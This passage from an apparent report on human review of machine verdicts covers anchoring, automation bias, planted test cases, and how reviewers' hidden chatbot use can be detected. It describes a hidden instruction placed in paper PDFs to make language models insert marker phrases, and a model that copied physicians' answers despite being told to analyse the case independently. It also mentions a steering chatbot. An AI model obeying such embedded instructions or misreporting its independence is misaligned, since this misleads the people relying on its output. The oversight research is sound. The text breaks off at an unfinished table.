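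The errors spread further if the office uses the labels to tune a model. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common setup in which a language model grades other models' answers, a person corrects the grades, and developers add the corrections to the model's instructions as examples. A wrong grade the person let through then becomes an example of a correct one. In the benefit office, Celia's final decisions would pass all 50 errors on to a new model, and Amara's would pass on 14.

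*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* accepts that having people label a test set before they see any machine output removes anchoring, but objects that it leaves them alone with a hard task. Two annotators may read the same grading rules differently, and people revise their criteria as they go. The paper proposes instead that experts list the facts a good answer should contain and that a model search the answers for those facts. The experts still decide what matters, but the model can make mistakes when it matches facts to text.

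A commit-before-reveal log offers another source of labels, because it keeps reviewers' first decisions separate from their final ones. The office can act on the final decisions and test its machine against the first ones, ideally with a senior panel to settle the disputed claims.

### Where the pull is strong and where it is weak

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the effect of order depended on the kind of finding. The table shows how often the radiologists accepted findings the AI had flagged.

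| Flagged findings | Flags visible from the start | First decision before the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Not critical to the animal's health | 76% | 65% |
| Critical | 67% | 65% |
| Radiologists likely to disagree | 73% | 64% |

On findings where radiologists usually agree, order made almost no difference. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into critical findings and paid less attention to the flags. But the researchers chose this breakdown only after seeing the main results, and with 19 radiologists some differences between categories would appear by chance.

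Other experiments fit the pattern. Schroeder and colleagues chose labels that are open to interpretation, and the suggestions had a very large effect. The two ad reviewers who worked without AI findings hardly agreed about which products were wrong (kappa 0.17), and the findings changed more answers about the product than about any other question. In the court simulation, by contrast, students could check a date against the quoted page in seconds, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

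In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathology experts moved their estimates further toward the AI's figure when they were short of time. They moved toward it whether doing so made the estimate better or worse. All the experts had made their own estimates before seeing the figure, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helps under time pressure.

It is less clear how far results from online workers apply to professionals. Agudo and colleagues used lay people partly because Green and Chen had found that they behave like professionals in judicial tasks. Fogliato and colleagues expect experts to differ, because experts have settled ways of working and may be reluctant to take advice from a machine. No experiment described here gave the same task to both groups.

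A finding of no difference in accuracy does not mean that the verdict had no influence. Where Fogliato and colleagues considered the true answers most reliable, radiologists who saw the flags from the start were right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These effects partly cancel out. If they held for any machine, showing the verdict first would change accuracy by

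2*a* − 4(1 − *a*) percentage points,

where *a* is the share of cases that the machine gets right. The result is zero when *a* is two-thirds. Above that, reviewers would make fewer errors if they saw the verdict first, and below it they would do better to decide first. The figures behind this threshold are too uncertain for an office to rely on it, but an office with a very accurate machine should not expect fewer errors merely from withholding the verdict.

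## What reviewers do after the reveal

A reviewer who disagrees with the machine's verdict can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose Bruno correctly finds an applicant eligible, but the machine's verdict is "not eligible". He may change his decision only because the verdict is different. On another claim, he may be wrong and keep his answer, even though the verdict gives him good reason to look again.

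Even experts can give up their own conclusions for little reason. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes research in which forensic examiners re-examined the same fingerprints they had once judged to match. When told that an earlier evaluation had matched the prints by mistake, they were likely to switch to "no match" or "cannot decide".

People also hold on to early answers. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which students acted as jurors and gave a tentative verdict before their final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. Some of this consistency is reasonable, since a person who finds half of the evidence convincing may well find all of it convincing. People also give less weight to advice that contradicts their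 early answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment revised only about one in 20 of the decisions that conflicted with the AI's.

### How the machine's accuracy changes the balance

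Which mistake does more damage depends on how good the machine is. Amara, the careful official, judges 90% of claims correctly before she sees the machine's verdict. When they disagree, she switches to the machine's answer in 80% of the cases where it is right and keeps her own in 80% of the cases where she is right. The table shows how her disagreements turn out over 1,000 claims with a good machine and with one that has broken down. It assumes that she treats both machines alike and that her errors are independent of theirs.

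| | Machine right on 95% | Machine right on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a right answer | 76 | 40 |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 9 | 90 |
| Kept a right answer | 36 | 360 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 19 | 10 |

The good machine raises her from 900 right decisions to 967. The broken one lowers her to 850, although she judges as well as ever. If *m* is the share of claims that the machine gets right, her revisions help as long as

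0.8 × 0.1 × *m* > 0.2 × 0.9 × (1 − *m*),

which holds when *m* is above about 69%.

Amara should become more sceptical of the broken machine, because she now disagrees with it on 500 claims instead of 140, but an experiment with doctors suggests that many people in her position would not.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians (who work under supervision) and 11 experienced doctors. Each heard 40 recordings through headphones and saw two visual displays of the sound.

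The participants read that the AI had been right on 96% of cases when its developers validated it, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer just before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could replay the recording and revise. All participants rated their trust in the system after every fifth recording. Schlicker and colleagues expected the people who decided first to be better at catching the AI's mistakes.

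Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last. In that last block, people who decided before seeing the AI's answer gave a correct final answer on 52% of sounds, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The last block tests only whether people keep a correct first decision. The question had two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so anyone who disagreed with it was right, and switching would make them wrong. In the group that decided first, unassisted accuracy had not declined significantly over the four blocks and was higher than final accuracy, so people gave up some of their right answers. Their final accuracy on the last ten sounds was 52%. If their first answers were right on, say, 75% of those sounds, they abandoned about three in ten of their right answers.

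This is good evidence that deciding first did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the blocks, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.037), but did not differ overall. Scores in the last block also varied widely between people. With 24 people in each group, a gap as large as 12.5 points in that block alone would turn up about 9% of the time if order made no difference.

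Schlicker and colleagues point to the relation between confidence and trust to explain why people abandoned right answers they had worked out themselves. Among those who decided first, confidence in their unassisted answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although the answers were about as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. The advertised 96% may have led people to blame themselves for the growing number of disagreements.

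The explanation is plausible, and Schlicker and colleagues offer it tentatively. It is based on when each decline became large enough to detect. Participants rated their confidence ten times per block and their trust only twice, so a decline in trust was harder to detect. Over the whole experiment, confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03.

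Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

This may be partly because each doctor sees too few disagreements to notice a change in the AI's accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right at first on 80% of sounds, independently of the AI. The doctor will disagree with the AI on 26% of sounds if the AI is right 90% of the time, and on 44% if it is right 60% of the time. In a block of ten sounds, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, and the doctor could easily attribute the increase to a run of hard cases. A hospital that pooled the first decisions of all 24 doctors would have 240 comparisons per block, enough to make the same change unmistakable. It could detect the change without knowing any of the true diagnoses, although somebody would still have to find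 out whether the AI had got worse or the cases had got harder. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

Other features of the experiment make it hard to say how far the result applies in a clinic. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording to give an extra sign that something was wrong, so the results there may reflect confusion as well as deference. The blocks always came in the same order. The doctors had no patient in front of them and no other test results. Few real systems would fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

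### Diagnoses with a strong model

With a better AI, most revisions are improvements. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose within an hour. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

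In one group, 27 participants saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before they answered. The 43 in the other group answered first, using ordinary sources such as Google or medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis and a comparison of that analysis with their answers, and kept or revised their answers.

Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The true difference plausibly lies between about 2 points in favour of answering first and nearly 8 points in favour of seeing the AI's analysis first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the paper calls clinically actionable decisions, the group that saw the AI's analysis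 first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

The group that answered first initially scored 75%, so the reveal helped them considerably. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the abstract), and neither group clearly beat it.

The actionable decisions were worth up to four points per case. After the reveal, the score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.) The rises were also larger, totalling 102 points, compared with 13 for the falls.

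Physicians had full marks on 61 cases before seeing the AI's output, leaving about 85 with room to improve. The score rose in roughly 60% of those. The other cases in this group don't show how often physicians wrongly kept their own answer, because the AI may not have given a better one in some of them. The score fell in 12 cases, and in each of these a physician replaced a better answer with a worse one.

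Physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, a difference that may be due to chance. Six physicians, all in the group that answered first, had not followed the instructions. Excluding them widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant.

### When the model has read the reviewer's answer

The AI's second opinion in this trial was less independent than it looked. The physicians pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that it often did not.

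The researchers checked 58 cases, half from each group. In the group that answered first, all three of the physician's diagnoses reappeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases. To see how much overlap would occur anyway, the researchers compared physicians' answers with lists the model had written without seeing those answers, and all three diagnoses appeared in 3% of cases. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

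The sample covered only two of the six written cases, and another language model judged whether two diagnoses meant the same thing. Even so, the difference between 14 out of 29 and one out of 29 is too large to dismiss. The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25, and newer models may copy less.

The copying may explain part of the disadvantage on actionable decisions, because a second opinion that repeats the first adds less. The trial tested a version of the protocol in which the model could see the physician's answers, and a model that never saw them might have helped more. A few physicians broke the trial's rules by pasting in only the case, so the model had no answers to copy.

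### Forcing methods, flags and traffic lights

Having people decide first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods that interrupt a person's thinking. In 2026 Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three such methods with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations. The methods failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, which fits an earlier finding by Buçinca and colleagues that such people benefit least.

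How the machine phrases its verdict may matter more. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without an AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups sent the police more often if the person was an African-American or Muslim man. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case without recommending a response, the decisions stayed unbiased.

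These people had not recorded a first decision, so the experiment does not show how they would have revised one. But it suggests that a benefit office could try revealing "the payer on 12 March is a company" before "not eligible". Bruno would then learn the fact he had missed without being told what to conclude from it.

Another approach is to tell reviewers when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different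 families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

The result is encouraging, but the traffic light is itself a machine verdict. A physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light would have scored well without examining the case. If all three rating models shared an error with ChatGPT, the light would be green and the physician would have another reason to accept the mistake. The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure. In a commit-before-reveal protocol, the light should appear with the verdict, after the first decision.

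Seeing a machine's verdict can influence a reviewer's judgement in later cases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which people classified 60 tissue samples, most of them with an AI's help, and then 25 more without it, to test whether they had adopted the AI's bias. A warning about the AI's errors reduced this effect. If an office shows its officials a biased machine's verdicts all year, the same bias may appear in the judgements they record before each reveal.

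### What fingerprint examiners learned from the Mayfield case

Forensic science has a worked-out answer to how far people may change a first judgement. In 2004 a computer search returned the prints of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as one of several candidates for a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. The FBI matched the fingerprint to Mayfield and arrested him, but the Spanish police then matched it to another man. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later found that the FBI's examiners had reasoned backwards, "finding" matching details in the blurred Madrid print after studying Mayfield's clear ones.

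Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, connects this error with linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which the examiner studies the crime-scene print and documents its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner is never given irrelevant facts. Dror reports that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match.

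Examiners sometimes have to revise their analysis, because a good print can show that an apparent smudge in the poor one was a real feature. A version of the method that Dror and colleagues published in 2015 restricts these changes. The examiner rates their confidence in each feature before seeing the suspect's print, and afterwards can change only the features rated low.

Bruno could work the same way. Before the reveal, he records that he is certain of the March deposit's amount and date but only 70% sure that it is a loan. After seeing the verdict, he can reopen that question, and he settles it by checking the payer's name. If he had recorded that he was certain it was a loan, he could not change that answer by himself and would have to pass the claim to a colleague.

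The rule has two weaknesses. It leaves confident mistakes in place, at least until the colleague has looked. It also relies on confidence ratings, but the doctors in Schlicker's experiment became less confident even though their unassisted answers stayed about as good. If a failing machine kept contradicting a reviewer, the reviewer would mark more and more points as uncertain, leaving more sound decisions open to change.

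A machine verdict is an opinion about a file that Bruno has already read. It also differs in this way from a suspect's fingerprint, which is evidence because an examiner has to see both prints to compare them. Bruno can use the verdict to decide where to look, but his reason for changing his judgement should come from the file.

An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of evidence. According to Otgaar and colleagues, the expert starts with the evidence to be judged and takes the rest in order, beginning with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias. Experts can disagree about which evidence that is. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about abuse, given a recording of the interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording and then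 read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would swap the first two steps. Supporters of the recording called it the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotion would sway them.

The order is easier to settle for a machine's output. The office could show Bruno the passage the model relied on, then the model's reason, and finally its verdict and confidence, letting him revise his judgement at each step. The office could then tell from the log whether he changed his mind on seeing the bank statement again or only on seeing the words "not eligible". Three reveals per claim would take time, so the office might use them only when Bruno and the model disagree.

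### Rules for revising a decision

The log keeps both decisions, so managers can see every revision, but they should not treat revisions as mistakes. Officials will stick with wrong answers if they are penalised for each revision, and will give up correct answers if they have to justify every disagreement with the machine.

For the same reason, the office should require a written reason whether the reviewer keeps or changes the first decision. Requiring reasons only after a disagreement, as VioGén does, favours the machine's verdict, while requiring them only after a revision favours the reviewer's first decision, even if it was wrong. The reason should cite something in the file. For example, a reviewer could switch because "the payer is the applicant's employer", but not because "the model is usually right", unless the office has decided that its reviewers should defer to the model.

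Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons may improve the record more than it improves their decisions. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. People who got no warning followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. There was no sign that writing a response helped people resist, though with 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

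A third reader can catch mistakes both in answers the reviewer kept and in answers she changed, but an office that can't send every disagreement to one has to choose which to send first. With the good machine in the table above, Amara keeps her answer on 55 claims and is wrong on 19 of them, about one in three. She switches on 85 and is wrong on nine, about one in nine, so the third reader should start with the answers she kept. With the broken machine, the third reader should start with the answers she changed, because she is wrong on 90 of those 130 and on only ten of the 370 she kept.

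An office often does not know which of these machines it has. A sharp rise in disagreements before the reveal is the best early sign that the machine has got worse. Until someone finds the cause, the third reader should review a random sample of both the answers reviewers kept and those they changed. If the machine is broken, the office should stop showing its verdicts, because Amara does better alone.

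## How a reviewer can commit without judging

A valid seal shows that Celia recorded an answer before the system showed her the machine verdict, but not where she got that answer. She could have clicked at random, asked a chatbot, heard the verdict from a colleague or guessed it from experience. Some of these shortcuts ruin her figures, but others make her look better than Amara, who reads every file.

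### Placeholders and safe guesses

The simplest shortcut is to enter a placeholder judgement. Celia opens a claim, seals "eligible" within seconds to get past the first screen, and starts assessing the claim once she can see the verdict. She may then study it carefully, but she is still doing verdict-first review, and the verdict can anchor her as it anchored Bruno.

If a reviewer habitually enters placeholder judgements, the log shows quick seals, frequent revisions and a kappa near zero. Celia's reasons are also a sign, because "meets the criteria" would fit any claim. If her form required her to cite where in the file she found her reason, as Bruno's does, she would at least have to open the file or get a chatbot to read it.

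Other officials seal the usual answer and keep it after they see the machine's verdict. Dimitri does this on every claim, so he is easy to detect from his kappa of 0. An official who reads the short files and approves the long ones unread is harder to catch, because his judgements on the short files raise his kappa above zero. The office could compare how often he refuses short and long files. If he refuses a tenth of the short files and none of the long ones, and a senior panel finds ineligible claims equally often in both, he is probably not reading the long ones.

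### Asking another model

Celia could also photograph the file and ask a chatbot on her phone. Suppose the chatbot, like the office's machine, is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 claims, and 40 of those errors are the same as the machine's. If Celia seals whatever the chatbot answers, she agrees with the machine on 980 claims and is right on 950, while Amara agrees with it on 860 and is right on 900. Celia does worse than Amara only on the 50 claims the machine gets wrong, where her first decision is right 10 times and Amara's 45 times. The office can't see that until somebody establishes the true answers.

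The best evidence on how often people do this comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help from them. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report three measures of how well reviewers followed the ban.

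| Reviewers under the ban | Share |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who admitted using a model in an anonymous survey | 22.5% |
| Reviews that a hidden instruction caught | about 1.5% |
| Reviews that AI-detection software did not class as human-written | 47.8% |

The hidden instruction gives the lowest figure and the strongest proof. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how each paper's PDF contained hidden text telling any language model to put two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who wrote the review without a language model would almost never use both. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people and rejected 497 papers that some of these reviewers had submitted. But the trick worked mainly on people who uploaded the PDF and pasted the output into their review, and it was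 public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

The survey figure could be too high or too low. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and the organisers left out those they had already caught. The detection software can mistake a person's own review for a model's if a model polished the wording. Polishing also broke the rule, but it doesn't mean the model judged the paper.

Even an exact count of rule-breakers would overstate how many let a model decide for them. Of all the reviewers who used one, including those with permission, 74% used it to polish their text and 67% to understand the paper. Some admitted that it had influenced their judgement. Many blamed their workload. About three-quarters of users thought the model had improved their reviews, so people who break such a rule may not think they are doing a worse job.

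Figures from elsewhere are harder to compare because the rules differ. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) lists one conference that bans using models to write any part of a review and another that permits it if the reviewer discloses it. In a survey by IOP Publishing (2025), a publisher of physics journals, more than a third of respondents admitted using AI to write or augment reviews. Many publishers, but not all, forbid this, so some of these respondents may not have broken any rule.

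Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, followed ten cancer journals that banned AI from peer review in late 2023. Software flagged 34 reviewer comments in the quarter after the ban, down from 46. (The abstract reports a drop of more than 50%, but its own counts give 26%.) The number then rose again, and in 2024 the software flagged 4.8% of comments.

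Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, vary even more. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones on two platforms (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). When the survey had no rule against AI, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, they suspected none of them, though the drop from four people to none could be chance.

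Researchers blocked copying and pasting in a study on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model, and 29.4% gave junk answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an opinion. The block may have led some people to give junk answers instead of using a chatbot.

The office would find chatbot use harder to detect than Xu and Malkin did. Their main clue was that participants copied the questions and pasted in long answers, whereas Celia can read "not eligible" on her phone and click a button. The office couldn't identify her by her speed either, because the suspected users in the survey took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although that difference may be chance.

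An instruction hidden in the claim file could catch an official who pastes a chatbot's reason into the form. The office would have to run its own machine on a clean copy of the file, or the instruction would end up in that machine's verdict too. Officials could also work in a room without phones when they seal their first decisions on a sample of claims. Since some will want help with a difficult rule, the office could offer them an approved model that logs every question, as some of the ICML reviewers proposed for conferences. The office would then know which first decisions had help.

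### A colleague who has seen the verdict

Suppose two officials, Amara and Bruno, judge the same claim. If Amara finishes first, she sees the verdict while Bruno is still working, and she might mention it to him over lunch before he has sealed his answer.

A single record cannot show whether Bruno knew the machine's verdict before he committed his own, but many records can if a computer randomly decides whether he or the machine judges each claim first. Without a leak, Bruno should agree with the machine equally often in either order. If he agrees on 81.5% of claims when he goes first and 90% when he goes second, somebody is probably telling him the machine's verdicts. The office would need about 260 claims in each order to detect a gap of that size reliably.

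The office can more easily prevent the leak by holding back the verdict until both officials have sealed their decisions. It should also not tell officials who else has a claim. Neither measure helps if the officials agree to compare notes before sealing. In Xu and Malkin's survey, two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. None of the Prolific participants had closely related addresses.

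### Learning to predict the machine

Every reveal teaches an official something about the machine. After 2,000 claims, Bruno may know that it counts almost any large deposit as income. He can then record his prediction of the machine's verdict instead of his own judgement of whether the applicant is eligible. He may do so without noticing, since people who had worked with a biased AI on tissue samples went on to show the same bias when they classified samples alone.

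Bruno's agreement with the machine before the reveal would rise over the months if he were picking up its mistakes, but it would also rise if he were learning from a good machine. His judgements on the claims the machine gets wrong help separate the two explanations. Bruno is right on 85% of claims, so if his errors are independent of the machine's, he should avoid about 42 of the 50 errors it makes per 1,000 claims. If after a year he avoids only 25 of the 50, he has probably picked up the machine's mistakes along with what it gets right.

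The office can also test for this when it changes models, by keeping the old one running in the background. An official who has been predicting the old model will keep matching its verdicts for a while, including on claims where the new model and the evidence support a different answer.

Using the protocol on only a sample of claims does not slow this learning, because officials see the machine's verdict on all the others. Feedback from the senior panel would help more than feedback from the machine, because Bruno would learn what the right answer was, but the panel can give it for only a small share of claims.

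### When the machine prepares the evidence

A reviewer can also reach the machine's conclusion without seeing or guessing its verdict. Suppose a model condenses each 60-page file to one page, and the summary of a claim leaves out the employer's name beside the March deposit. Amara reads the summary carefully, concludes that the deposit was a loan, and finds the applicant eligible. The machine missed the same name and also finds the applicant eligible. The two recorded answers match, but both depend on one model's reading of the file.

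Working from the machine's summaries can raise Amara's agreement with the machine while making her first decisions less accurate, so an office that tracked only agreement would think the summaries had helped. Suppose 40 of the machine's 50 errors come from facts that its summaries also omit, and Amara judges everything else as well as before. She repeats those 40 errors and avoids nine of the other ten. Her agreement with the machine rises from 86% to 89.6%, while the accuracy of her first decisions falls from 90% to 86.4%.

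Highlights do the same thing less completely, because Amara can still read the rest of the page if she has time. Leaving out a score does not make prepared evidence neutral either. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, the AAAI 2026 conference added model-written reviews without scores to its first review stage. A reviewer who read one before writing their own could still adopt its list of weaknesses.

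ICML's more permissive rule let reviewers use a model to understand a paper but not to judge it. Understanding and judging are hard to keep separate if the model's explanation omits the paper's main flaw.

The log should therefore record the exact summary and highlights the official saw, and which original pages they opened. Better still, officials could work from the original file until they have sealed a first decision. If the files are too long for that, the office can give officials the full file for a random sample of claims and check whether they catch more of the machine's errors on those claims than on the rest.

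### Planted cases at the airport

Airports have long planted cases with known answers to test whether security officers, known as screeners, are looking. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to spot it, and a message then shows whether they did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give three purposes. Planted threats keep screeners used to finding something, because people tend to miss real threats when they are so rare. They also give screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Finally, they let the airport measure how many threats each screener catches.

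*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, sets out how the software must work. The software must not signal that an image is coming. It must store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and only authorised people may access its controls. Some systems show a complete picture of a different bag with a threat inside. Screeners using these systems must not be able to see the real bags, and should not see the same picture again within 12 months.

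The benefit office could plant a fictional claim or add a false document to a real one. The second method looks more natural but puts a real applicant at risk if nobody removes the document in time. A fictional claim is safer, but it works only if officials cannot look the applicant up in another register and find that no such person exists.

The most useful planted claim comes from an ineligible applicant whom the machine and other common models classify as eligible. An official will get this claim wrong if they record the usual answer, ask a chatbot, hear the verdict from a colleague or predict the machine's verdict. The same claim also tests whether an official who was right at first switches to the machine's answer after seeing it. The office also needs some eligible claims that the machine wrongly refuses, because otherwise an official could pass every test by refusing everyone.

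### How many to plant

The airport regulation requires the percentage of planted images to be adjustable, but its rules for the software don't set one. The number of planted claims the office needs depends on how much skipping it wants to detect. Amara would get 90% of the planted ineligible claims right. An official who examines half of the files and approves the rest would get 45%, and one who skips only a tenth of them would get 81%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing officials, the office would need about 13 planted claims per official to distinguish the first official from Amara, and about 240 per official to distinguish the second.

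An official who decides 2,000 claims a year would see 20 planted ones if the office planted 1%. Within a year, that is enough to find somebody who skips half the files, but not somebody who cuts corners now and then. Planting more takes time and might also lead officials to refuse more real applicants, because adding 100 ineligible claims to every 1,000 would raise the share of ineligible claims from 10% to 18%.

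### What detection rates show

Earlier studies found that screeners catch about 80% to 90% of planted threats, and the average was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. At many airports, a screener who falls below the minimum rate must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

These rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because some planted images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners found 34% unrealistic, either because the object sat at an impossible angle or because no terrorist would put it there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. They found 65% unrealistic when the object was among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it was in a bag.

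However, the unrealistic images cannot explain most of the 88%, because even if screeners had caught every one, they would still have had to catch about 82% of the realistic ones to average 88%. The 34% does not measure how often screeners recognise planted images at work, because they gave these ratings at leisure, knew that every picture contained a planted object, and could press a button to see where it was. The greater uncertainty is whether a real attacker would hide a weapon better than the software does. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the rates more suitable for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

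A low rate can mislead too. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted in a paper. Perhaps few of the reviewers read closely, or perhaps the flaw was too subtle even for those who did. The office should first try out each planted claim on officials who have plenty of time and no machine verdict. If they miss it too, Celia's missing it is only weak evidence that she isn't reading closely.

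### How officials learn to spot them

Planted cases stop working if people recognise them. Screeners may begin to look for badly placed images instead of weapons. In the office, a manager who invents claims may give them all round numbers and tidy paperwork. Suppose Celia recognises a third of the planted claims at a glance, judges those as accurately as Amara would, and guesses "approve" nine times out of ten on all other claims. She would get about 37% of the planted ineligible claims right but only 10% of the real ineligible ones.

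The office can make planted claims from old files, with new names and dates, and have them arrive at random times. Each official should get different ones, since colleagues talk. To test whether the planted claims look real, the office can show officials an equal mix of real and planted claims and ask which are which. If they do no better than chance, the planted claims are good enough. The office also needs to replace the claims regularly, because a newer chatbot may correctly handle claims that an older one got wrong.

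### What officials get rewarded for

Suppose a manager pays reviewers a bonus when the judgement they record before the reveal agrees with the machine's verdict, believing that agreement shows good independent judgement. Celia, using her chatbot, scores 98% and Amara scores 86%. Amara loses points on the 45 claims per 1,000 where she is right and the machine is wrong, which are the claims the office needs her for. The bonus rewards the shortcuts that the protocol is meant to exclude. A bonus for disagreement would be no better, since reviewers could earn it by disagreeing at random.

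Speed targets also lead reviewers to guess, but less obviously. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a guess takes one, an official with seven hours can examine 42 claims. To meet a target of 60 a day, she can examine only 40 and has to guess the other 20. Even an honest official has to choose which files to guess on, and she will probably choose the long ones.

Planted claims can offset this pressure only if the penalty for failing them is large enough. A guess saves Celia nine minutes. If 1% of claims are planted and all of those are ineligible, approving a claim unread instead of examining it raises her chance of failing a test by 0.9 percentage points. An official who cares only about her time would keep guessing unless each failure led to at least 9 / 0.009 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, of extra training. With 5% planted, the figure falls to 200 minutes. Lowering the target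 to 42 claims a day removes the need to guess, but the office would then have to hire more officials or let applicants wait longer.

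## What independence proves and what it does not

Suppose the housing-benefit office tells an applicant that an official "independently confirmed" the machine's refusal. That could mean three different things:

- The verdict on the screen did not cause the official's first decision.
- The official's errors are unrelated to the machine's. Once the true answer is given, a mistake by one tells nothing about whether the other is mistaken too. Statisticians call this conditional independence.
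- The official was competent and careful.

An intact seal supports only the claim that the reviewer recorded a decision before the verdict appeared on screen. If Bruno sealed his decision at 10:24 and the verdict appeared at 10:25, seeing it on screen cannot have influenced that decision. The verdict could still have reached him earlier by another route, such as a colleague or a summary the model wrote. The seal also covers only his first decision, not the final one that affects the applicant.

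Any one of the three claims can be false when another is true. An official who decides every case by tossing a coin is not influenced by the machine and makes errors unrelated to the machine's, but is not careful. Amara can be careful and never see a verdict, yet share the machine's errors because both follow a guideline that misstates the income rules. She can also study every page with the verdict in front of her. To support all three claims, the office needs the seal and access records to show that she had not seen the verdict, true answers to check whether her errors are related to the machine's, and planted cases or written reasons to show how well she works.

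### What shared errors do to an agreed answer

If Amara is right on 90% of claims and the machine on 95%, and their errors are independent, they share five errors per 1,000 claims. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and changes only the number of shared errors.

| Claims both get wrong | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
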